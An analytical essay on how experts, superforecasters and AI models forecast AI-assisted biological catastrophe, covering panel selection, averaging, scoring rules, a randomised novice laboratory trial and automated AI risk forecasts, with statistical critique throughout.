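Some experts reply that biological attacks have been rare because few people have had the ability to carry them out. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI could give that ability to malicious but otherwise average people, and that if enough of them have an easy way to kill millions, one will eventually do it. On this view, the thousands of biologists who have not carried out attacks are weak evidence that wider access would be safe, because people who complete a doctorate differ from those who commit massacres.

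The disagreement therefore depends mainly on why attacks have been rare. AI could make them more common if would-be attackers have lacked the ability, but it would change much less if capable people have lacked the desire. Both are probably true to some degree. Righetti's model of a lone attacker allows for both, but its result depends heavily on how many people would try, and his evidence for that number was among his weakest.

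Forecasters can disagree even about how to use the historical record. Williams reports that the tournament teams disagreed about whether to count only confirmed attacks, or also suspected attacks, failed attempts and cases in which somebody would have used a biological weapon if they could have got one. Most counted only events that would have met the question's definition, which gave them a count of zero for most questions. For natural pandemics that kill more than 1% of humanity, they usually started from a rate of 0.3% to 0.35% a year, or about 20% to 24% by 2100. They then adjusted this down a long way in their final forecasts, because most thought that vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance had made the past a poor guide.

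The absence of past attacks does not by itself justify a very low forecast. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for events that have never happened, adds one imaginary occurrence and two imaginary years to the record. Fifty years without a deliberate attack that killed 100,000 people would give 1/52, or about 1.9% a year, which is six times the 2025 panel's median for attacks and accidents together. Forecasts of 0.005% and 5% both rely on a theory, either of why such attacks do not happen or of why they soon will.

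### Who is on the panel

Organisers influence the answer when they choose whom to ask. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some of the tournament's experts through organisations that work on existential risk and through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers are particularly interested in such risks. The team therefore expects its biorisk experts to be more worried than, for example, people at a conference on global health security. Of the 14, eight were graduate students and four were policy researchers, and only one specialised in synthetic biology and one in bioengineering. Olvera interviewed people with decades of laboratory experience, but an article could call either group "biosecurity experts".

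Olvera thinks that the people who understand the risk best rarely write about it in public, and that advocacy organisations do write about it but have an incentive to stress the worst case. She may be right, but practising biologists also have something at stake, because alarm about their field could lead to restrictions on their work. Olvera also chose whom to interview, and a handful of conversations can't show what most practitioners think.

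Survey results also depend on which experts accept the invitation. Of the 826 invitations that Saeri and colleagues could track, 163 (20%) led to a completed survey. They warn that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, and participants rated only the risks in their own field, where they may be especially concerned. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30% of invited specialists would put a risk at 30% and the rest would put it at 5%, for an average of 12.5%. If 40% of the more worried group reply but only about 11% of the others do, the response rate is still 20%, but the published average is 20% instead of 12.5%.

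Inviting more people does not fix this if the same circle keeps answering. Transformer quotes David Manheim on how rare terrorism is. He also gave Olvera feedback on her article and is a contributing author on Saeri and colleagues' study, and many of that study's contributing authors served on its panel. This overlap is not improper, but surveys that draw on one small community are not independent confirmations of each other.

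Funding is the hardest influence to assess. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for Saeri and colleagues' work and reviewed its design, though they state that the bank did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included risk managers from financial companies as well as academics, government officials and staff of AI safety institutes. Nothing indicates that the bank changed a result. But the design includes the list of risks, the thresholds and the scale, which affect the numbers at least as much as the choice of participants does, so a funder's comments on the design are especially worth knowing.

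Superforecasters are also selected, for their accuracy on questions that were settled within months or a few years. Staying close to past frequencies usually works well on such questions, but it may work less well for forecasts about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts performed about equally overall on the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, so the results give no strong reason to prefer either group.

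### One number or two

Averaging works well when people answer the same question and differ through ordinary error. The 62% and 70% figures from 2026 are a good example. Their average is 66%, and no sensible decision depends on which of the three numbers is right.

Whether people share the same information also matters. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) recounts an example from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind the Good Judgment Project. Ten advisers each tell the US president that a raid has a 70% chance of success. If they have all read the same intelligence, the president should believe 70%. If each has separate evidence, the president should be more than 70% confident, because the combined evidence is stronger than any one adviser's. Tetlock found that moving group forecasts towards 0% or 100% in this way improved accuracy in the geopolitical tournament.

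That remedy could mislead on rare harms, because pushing a 1% forecast towards zero assumes that the evidence behind it made the harm look less likely. Suppose two experts both start from a 0.1% chance of an attack, and each then learns something different that makes it ten times likelier, so both forecast 1%. Their combined evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by about a hundred, which raises its probability to roughly 9%. If they had learned the same thing, the answer would be 1%. An organiser who sees only the two forecasts cannot tell which answer is right, and has to ask what each expert knew and what probability they started from.

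Averaging misleads readers when a panel contains two groups with different theories. The arithmetic mean of the tournament's 0.01% and 1% is about 0.5%, and the geometric mean is 0.1%, but neither matches the median forecast of either group. Pooling everybody before taking the median would give a result close to the superforecasters' figure, because the organisers recruited far more of them: 73 answered the final survey, compared with seven biorisk experts.

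A policymaker who needs one number, for instance to calculate expected deaths, can take the arithmetic mean of the two groups' forecasts, but should state openly that this treats the groups as equally likely to be correct. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats the tournament as the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, but cautions that superforecasters and experts disagree substantially. Anyone who builds on such forecasts can run the calculation once with each group's figure. If both results favour the same policy, the disagreement does not matter for that decision. If they favour different policies, an average would hide that the choice depends on whether to believe 73 generalists or seven specialists.

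## How accurate have the forecasts been where they could be checked?

Forecasts of an epidemic in 2028 cannot yet be scored, but the panels that made them also answered questions whose outcomes are now known. One panel predicted how many novices would succeed in a laboratory trial, and another predicted when AI models would match expert virologists. Most forecasters overestimated how well novices would do with help from AI models, and underestimated how well the models would do on test questions by themselves.

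### How to score a probability

A 70% forecast can be right even if the event doesn't happen, so judging a forecaster takes many forecasts and a rule for scoring them. The most common rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The table scores three invented forecasters on four questions, with each score in brackets.

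| What happened | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster | Always says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80% (0.04) | 100% (0) | 50% (0.25) |
| No | 30% (0.09) | 0% (0) | 50% (0.25) |
| No | 10% (0.01) | 0% (0) | 50% (0.25) |
| Yes | 60% (0.16) | 10% (0.81) | 50% (0.25) |
| Average score | 0.075 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The bold forecaster was exactly right three times out of four, but one confident mistake left them barely ahead of the person who always says 50%. Exaggerating also worsens the expected score. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.25 if they say 90%.

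A good score takes more than calibration. If three in ten questions turn out "yes", a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but has not distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration also takes more forecasts to check when probabilities are small. Ten forecasts of 10% should include about one event, while a thousand separate forecasts of 0.3% should include only about three.

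Forecasts of a quantity, such as the success rate in a trial, need a different scoring rule. Forecasters give a central value and a range, and they score well if the range is narrow and contains the true value.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best check so far comes from Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, four-fifths of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use ordinary web resources and 77 to use the web and the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received a list of objectives and an inventory that included materials they didn't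 need, but nobody taught them the techniques.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main result would be the share of each group that completed three core tasks: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Five of the 76 people who had only the web completed all three, as did four of the 77 who had models.

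Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict both success rates before the results were in. The table compares each group's median predictions with the results and with the figures Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial.

| | Web only | Web and AI models | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% | not published |
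| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median forecaster expected about 21 of the 77 people with models to succeed, and four did. If each of them had really had a 27% chance, a result that low would occur about once in a million trials, so bad luck cannot explain the miss. The 12% forecast for the 76 people in the other group may not have been far off, because a true 12% chance would produce five or fewer successes about one time in eleven. The forecasters came closer to both results than the people who designed the trial did.

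It is harder to say whether the models raised the success rate in relative terms. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the doubling that the median forecaster expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against a 27% success rate than against the models being useful.

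Partial results suggest that the models helped somewhat. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of them completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of the others. A pooled statistical analysis of all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the low completion rates were clear, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had committed to in advance. Active Site's own summary of the study, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, describes a positive trend that is not statistically significant.

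The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and they did the tasks separately instead of completing one continuous project. But they could not study between sessions, as a motivated attacker would. Two-fifths of the participants with access to models never showed a model a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

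### Why the models helped so little

Forecasters had good reason to expect more. One of the trial's authors recalls, in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, that o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Novices can also use such knowledge on written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models, including o3 and others that Active Site's participants used, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

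The trial only partly supports explaining the difference by novices' lack of tacit knowledge. Growing cells depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the people with only the web managed it, many more than the organisers had expected. Far fewer completed the DNA task, which depends more on analysing sequences and choosing the right materials. Hong and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for this task.

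*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) is a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and that the 2026 models gave more accurate advice than those of mid-2025. The trial's result may go out of date quickly if wrong advice held the novices back, but it should last longer if the cause was their lack of manual skill.

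After the forecasters learned the trial's result, Parry and colleagues asked them what a repeat would find. Their median forecast was that 7% of the group with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of them gave between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, but this narrow range reflects agreement among the forecasters, not precision about the outcome. In a group of 77, each person who succeeds adds 1.3 percentage points, so chance alone could easily move the result outside that range.

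### Did the superforecasters do better?

Superforecasters predicted the trial's results most accurately and virologists least accurately, but the differences between the groups of forecasters are statistically weak. Parry and colleagues compared superforecasters with the biosecurity experts and virologists combined, whose median forecasts were 20% for the web-only group and 40% for the group with models. The p-values were 0.727 and 0.239, respectively. If the two sets of forecasters did not really differ, a gap at least as large as the second would still appear about a quarter of the time. The strongest contrast was between virologists' forecasts and everyone else's for the group with models, with a p-value of 0.065, which is still above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

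Parry and colleagues also redrew their sample at random many times, and the groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the draws. They call this result robust, which is a little strong, since the order could have differed in almost a quarter of the draws.

Parry and colleagues also ranked the participants on 12 questions about the trial. The top fifth contained ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If all 77 participants had been equally good forecasters, the top 15 would have included none of the 17 virologists only about 1.5% of the time. However, Parry and colleagues say the one-fifth cutoff was arbitrary, and a comparison noticed after seeing the results deserves less weight than one planned beforehand.

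The ranking also depends on whether the forecast is of novices' success rate or of how much AI raises it. Virologists overestimated novices' success in general, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the techniques were to learn. But their medians imply that models raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that models double it. The virologists were closer on this increase, which matters more for AI policy. The trial therefore gives some reason to prefer superforecasters for predicting how many novices succeed, but not for predicting how much AI helps them.

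### Small changes to the risk forecasts

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Their median forecast for the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and only 26 of them lowered their forecast. The panel made much larger reductions to its estimates of how many novices could make a virus from start to finish.

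A small change is reasonable because the outbreak question includes laboratory accidents and attackers who are already skilled, and neither depends on novices. The question also concerns 2028, when people will have better models than those in the trial. Beforehand, the forecasters had also given higher estimates of outbreak risk when asked to imagine higher success rates, but their estimates rose more slowly than those rates.

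The spread of answers also narrowed considerably. Parry and colleagues treat this as a sign that evidence builds consensus, but the participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial result, so some may have moved towards the middle, as in any Delphi exercise. An organiser could separate the two effects by showing half of the panel only the result.

Accuracy on the trial made little difference to forecasts of outbreak risk. Among the 15 most accurate people, the median forecast was 0.18% before they learned the result and 0.10% afterwards. The earlier figure was lower than the full panel's median, but by less than a factor of two. The panel's upper quartile, 1%, was 200 times its lower quartile, 0.005%, so knowing who understood novices best resolves very little of the disagreement.

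### Models that arrived early

Forecasts about AI itself erred in the other direction. Most participants in the 2025 study expected that no model would match the top team of virologists on the VCT until after 2030, but when Williams and colleagues tested the models available in April 2025, they found that o3 already had. The test is not trivial, since 57 virologists helped develop it and many questions include images, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks that models had probably also met a second condition from the study, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

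Forecasters whose median date was after 2030 may still have thought 2025 possible. Someone can expect an event in 2032 and still give it a 5% chance of happening this year, and one in twenty such events does happen. But forecasters on another panel had made the same mistake about different tests. Of the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had answers by mid-2025, four concerned scores or prizes for AI models. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

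| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same improvements in AI models lie behind all four outcomes, so together they count for much less than four separate misses. If the outcomes were unrelated, multiplying their probabilities would give the chance of all four, about 3 in 100,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 2 in 1,000 on the experts', which is 65 times as high.

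Astral Codex Ten reports that some experts who think forecasting methods still work for AI see the errors from 2022 to 2026 as one correlated failure, after which forecasts should become accurate again. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from past frequencies and adjusting slightly suits AI badly, and that reasoning from a general theory, such as that models improve predictably with scale, works better. The blog's examples include the 5% chance that forecasters gave in summer 2026 to an AI solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year.

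The correlated-failure explanation works well for forecasts made at the same time but less well for later ones, because a forecaster who has just been surprised can start again from the new level of ability. Panels in 2022 and early 2025 and forecasters in 2026 each had that chance, yet each seems to have underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months. But in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panellists still gave low median forecasts for AI benchmarks, although the top quarter of superforecasters expected AI to reach at least 60% on a hard programming test by 2030.

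Not everyone errs this way. In December 2024, a forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for the end of 2025, and later found them somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue. One person's record is weak evidence, but collections of forecasting failures tend to leave out cases like this.

Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress, as both groups did for climate technology in the same tournament. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and domain experts predicted $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

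### Two panels and one threshold

Because o3 arrived early, the later panel answered after a model had matched the virologists, which created an accidental test of the 2025 study's main finding. Parry and colleagues do not compare the two surveys, and the differences in the table make any comparison rough.

| | Williams and colleagues | Parry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When | December 2024 to February 2025 | After August 2025 |
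| Whose median | 46 experts in biosecurity or laboratory biology | 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists |
| Event in 2028 | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage |
| Assumption about AI | A model matches the top team on the VCT in the first quarter of 2026 | None, though o3 had already done so |
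| Median | 1.5% (0.3% without the assumption) | 0.3% |

The later panel's median was lower even though it was asked about a broader event, which should be more likely. At least half of the first panel answered 1.5% or more when they imagined that a model had passed the test, while at most a quarter of the later panel answered more than 1%. With 46 people in one group and 77 in the other, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

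Two main explanations remain. The panels may have contained different kinds of people. The later panel's median included superforecasters, although in the first study superforecasters and experts gave similar answers. Or people may respond more strongly to an imagined test result than to a real one, because a question about a scenario focuses their attention on it, while a score that models reached months ago is one fact among many. Only asking the first panel again could show which explanation is right.

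A forecaster can reject the 1.5% forecast without being inconsistent, because the laboratory trial has since shown that test scores can be only loosely related to what novices achieve. But the later panel gave its 0.3% forecast before it knew the trial's result, so the trial can't explain why that forecast was lower.

### Why 190 years would not be long enough

Comparing panels shows whether people agree, but checking whether any of them is right about epidemics requires waiting for the outcome. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, a person who forecast 0.3% will have a Brier score of 0.000009 and a person who forecast 1.5% will have 0.000225. Both scores are nearly perfect, and the difference is far too small to identify the better forecaster.

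Suppose that the annual risk of an epidemic is constant, and that an observer starts out thinking 0.3% and 1.5% are equally likely to be its true value. A year without an epidemic has a 99.7% chance if the lower figure is right and a 98.5% chance if the higher one is, so each quiet year multiplies the odds in favour of the lower figure by 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. Those odds are 1.13 to one after ten quiet years, 1.8 to one after fifty and 3.4 to one after a hundred. They reach ten to one after about 190 years.

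Even if 0.3% is correct, there is a 43% chance of at least one epidemic within those 190 years. A single epidemic would multiply the odds in favour of the higher figure by five, because 1.5% is five times 0.3%, and it would take another 133 years without an epidemic to cancel that out.

Forecasts that are further apart are hardly easier to test. The lower quartile of the later panel's answers was 0.005% and the upper quartile 1%, a 200-fold difference. Even so, about 230 years would have to pass without the event before the odds reached ten to one in favor of the lower estimate, because most years would pass without it even if the higher estimate were right. The risk will not stay constant for that long, or even for two years, while AI models keep improving and governments respond. The estimates were also for 2028 alone, so they can be checked against only one year.

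Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, add that good short-term substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

### What a short-term record can vouch for

A forecaster's record is good evidence about further questions of the same kind. It makes sense to ask people who predicted the Active Site trial well about its repeat, and people who foresaw the models' scores about when the next ability will arrive. Records also help identify people who are careless with numbers. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and domain experts scored far better than educated members of the public, whose average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, roughly the gap between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

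The median of the participants' forecasts was also about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But individuals did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Always predicting that no epidemic will occur scores almost perfectly until one does, so a good score on questions about rare harms may show only that a forecaster expects the world to stay as it is.

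The tournament's accurate forecasters did not share a view of the long-run dangers, though agreement among them would have been useful. The institute compared participants' scores on the resolved questions with their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. The most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

The reason may be that the questions which resolve quickly are about different things from those that resolve slowly. An AI-assisted biological attack needs a capable model and someone who can use its advice and wants to attack. Benchmark questions test forecasts of the model's capability, and laboratory trials test forecasts of whether people can use its advice, but neither tests forecasts of whether anyone will want to attack. Some resolved tournament questions were about biological weapons, but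 when a rare attack does not occur, everyone who gave it a low probability gets nearly the same score, whatever they believe about why people do or do not attempt one.

More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is how many international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths will have occurred by then. Both superforecasters and domain experts expected about two. These forecasts will be easy to score, but such emergencies can start naturally, so a forecaster could get the number right and still be badly wrong about attacks.

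## Can AI forecasters take the place of human experts?

Updating a human panel's forecasts is slow. The members of the 2025 biosecurity panel gave theirs before o3 matched the virologists, and anyone who wants to know whether they have changed their minds has to recruit them again. AI models can answer the same questions every week. On the Forecasting Research Institute's website *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), four models give weekly forecasts of the probability of catastrophes from AI and other causes. The institute calls this a promising supplement to asking people, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. AI forecasters roughly match superforecasters on questions that resolve within months. But nobody can yet test them on harms as rare as an engineered epidemic, and four similar models probably provide less independent evidence than four people.

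### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a project that launched with four AI models: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic. The organisers chose the models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, taking no more than one from each model family. Each model searches the web itself, then submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The institute publishes the unweighted median of the four models' probabilities.

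The table compares the medians of 10 September 2026 with the answers the institute's human panel of AI experts gave to similar questions in May and June.

| Catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | Four AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
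| Any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' median estimate of the risk from AI by 2050 was three times the human experts'. Subtracting that risk from the total leaves 2.5% for all other causes in the models' forecasts and 2.2% in the experts'. These remainders are approximate because medians do not subtract exactly, but the two groups of forecasts seem to differ almost entirely on AI.

The four forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), and the published figure is their median, 6%. The middle two forecasts must therefore average 6%, which puts both between 4.5% and 7.5%, so three models roughly agree and Opus 5 is an outlier. The median depends a good deal on which models are included. If the forecasts were 1.5%, 5%, 7% and 7.5%, for example, replacing the model at 7.5% with a new one that also answered 1.5% would lower the median from 6% to 3.25%.

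The models' forecast has already changed. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), a Financial Times column from 23 September, gave their probability for 2050 as less than 5% for a catastrophe from AI and still 8.5% for one from any cause. Taken literally, within two weeks the models had lowered their estimate of the risk from AI by more than a percentage point and raised their estimate of the risk from everything else by the same amount, which looks more like noise than a response to new information.

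AIRO also forecasts human-caused epidemics at several levels of harm. Those probabilities are on its dashboard, not in the launch post, and they aren't directly comparable with the two biosecurity panels' 0.3% because the definitions of harm differ. AIRO counts deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage. For example, one threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The 2025 panel counted only deaths, and the later panel's threshold was 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. An epidemic that killed 20,000 people and cost $300 billion would meet AIRO's threshold but neither panel's.

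The models make conditional forecasts too. They first predict the best score that any model will have on the Epoch index six months later. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own prediction, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the median from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The best model could be hosted or open-weight, so the increase doesn't show how much risk open release adds. The institute's white paper contains preliminary forecasts under different policy scenarios. To be useful to a government, a forecast for a closed-weights rule would have to estimate the rule's causal effect, not just the risk conditional on the rule.

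### How accurate AI forecasters are

The Forecasting Research Institute bases its trust in AI forecasters largely on ForecastBench, its own benchmark. The organisers generate some questions automatically from records such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflict, and take others from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best model. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, generates sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and uses another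 model to analyse their reasoning and produce a final figure.

A system that is "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters may still be less accurate than they are. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, so a system exactly as accurate as the superforecasters would do at least as badly as it did about two times in five. The entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 and may well be slightly worse than superforecasters.

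The superforecasters last answered in 2024, and the institute extrapolates from those answers. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this compares constantly improving machines with people's performance at one point in time. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But the institute also says the extrapolation grows less reliable over time, and it plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

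Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms, but entrants receive the current market price with each question, so a system that simply copied it would do well. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Their similar scores on these questions may therefore mean only that both stay close to a good market price, which someone forecasting a rare epidemic seldom has.

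Metaculus also runs contests between AI systems and professional forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, reports that the AI systems trailed the professionals by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 8.9, 17.7 and 20.0 points in the next three quarters. The gap did not shrink over that year, although AI models improved quickly. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap has since nearly closed, but that professionals still led in spring 2026.

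The review also cautions against claims of parity based on questions whose answers were already known, because information about the outcome can leak into the test. ForecastBench avoids this by collecting systems' forecasts before the answers are known and scoring them afterward.

AIRO uses four models that the institute picked for general capability, not for a forecasting record. They do not include the specialised systems that lead ForecastBench, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind such systems. The lag may matter little by now, since the newest of the four models came out after the July results.

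### Conditional questions and progress in AI

A system can appear on ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after it submits its forecasts, while AIRO's longest forecasts run to 2100. The benchmark also does little to test forecasts of how a risk would change under some condition, which policymakers would most like to have. According to Astral Codex Ten, the institute tested such questions about a year earlier and found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, as if they did not fully understand the idea. Its staff expect gradual improvement but thought the models were still worse than top superforecasters.

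Organisers can detect some of these errors without waiting for any outcome. A model's forecasts for a high and a low index score must average to its unconditional forecast. If its forecast is 0.47% overall and 0.67% assuming the score lands in the upper half of its predicted range, its forecast for the lower half must be 0.27%. These checks only test whether the forecasts are consistent, but an organiser can run thousands of them on a model, whereas people would tire of them.

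Forecasts of harm from AI also depend on forecasts of AI progress, and both people and machines have underestimated that progress. The institute's staff told Astral Codex Ten that telling a model to assume fast progress does not work, because the model raises all its estimates about AI without working out what faster progress would imply. AIRO's risk forecasts may be too low if its models underestimate AI progress, or too high if the models overestimate what people can do with capable AI, as most human forecasters of the laboratory trial did.

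Harford sees an advantage in AIRO's lower thresholds, which start at about a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe losses of that size, which might provide information about larger risks. Forecasting them would at least give AI forecasters a track record on actual harm. However, the human panel expected most such events to come from cyberattacks and infrastructure failures, and a good record on those would be weak evidence that a forecaster can predict who might start an epidemic.

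### AI models in the role of experts

AI models can also simulate experts inside a risk model, each estimating a single factor such as the number of attackers. Murray and colleagues used simulated experts in their cyber risk models to produce estimates at scale, because critics often object that quantitative risk assessment takes too much work to extend. For ransomware attacks on small firms, they could compare the simulated experts with the nine human specialists.

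The simulated probability estimates closely followed the human ones. But the AI models often predicted much smaller increases in quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, and so estimated a lower total risk. The gap widened as the benchmark tasks became harder. The AI models also gave narrower ranges than the specialists, especially for the most capable AI.

The models and specialists may have agreed closely on probabilities partly because probabilities can't exceed 100%. If attackers already succeed at a step 60% of the time, two estimators who both expect AI to help can differ by at most 40 percentage points, whereas estimates of the number of attackers have no upper limit. The models' lower totals could be an error or an improvement, since nobody knows the true figures. Their narrower ranges are harder to defend because, without data linking benchmark scores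 to real attacks, there was no good reason for them to be narrower than the specialists'.

Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, describe the difficulty of getting well-calibrated estimates from domain experts as an obstacle to risk modelling. Simulated experts do not remove this obstacle if they are judged by how closely they match human experts. Jackson and colleagues also warn that AI systems can fail in ways that hide the errors in their output. They give this as a reason why AI is hard to assess, but it applies equally to an AI model that does the assessing. In the cyber study, one specialist checked all of the simulated estimates for implausible values, which would not catch plausible errors.

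### How many opinions four models are worth

Averaging improves a forecast when forecasters make different mistakes, but models trained on much the same text are likely to make the same ones. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question, the median was 5% and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did.

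The models' agreement is less reassuring because they may not have reached it independently. In their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. He warns that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging forecasts. If N forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, their average is as good as that of N/(1 + (N − 1)r) independent forecasters. Suppose r is 0.8 for AI models and 0.2 for people (both figures are invented). Four models are then equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, 241 models to 1.25, and 46 people to 4.6. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, but replacing one of AIRO's four models with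 one trained on different data might.

Answers also vary between runs of the same model. Kauk asked each model the question five times at every setting, and this variation accounted for nearly half of the differences among single answers. Averaging the five runs reduced its share to about 15%. Variation between runs could also explain some of the change between AIRO's launch figure and Harford's.

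AIRO's models can copy published forecasts more directly, because they search the web. A model asked about the risk of a human-caused epidemic can find the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2025 study, and if it copies the panel's 0.3%, its forecast adds no new evidence. The models' median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 6%, so they have not simply repeated the human panel's 2%, but a published figure can still pull a forecast towards it. The institute could test for this by running each question with and without access to published forecasts and reporting the difference.

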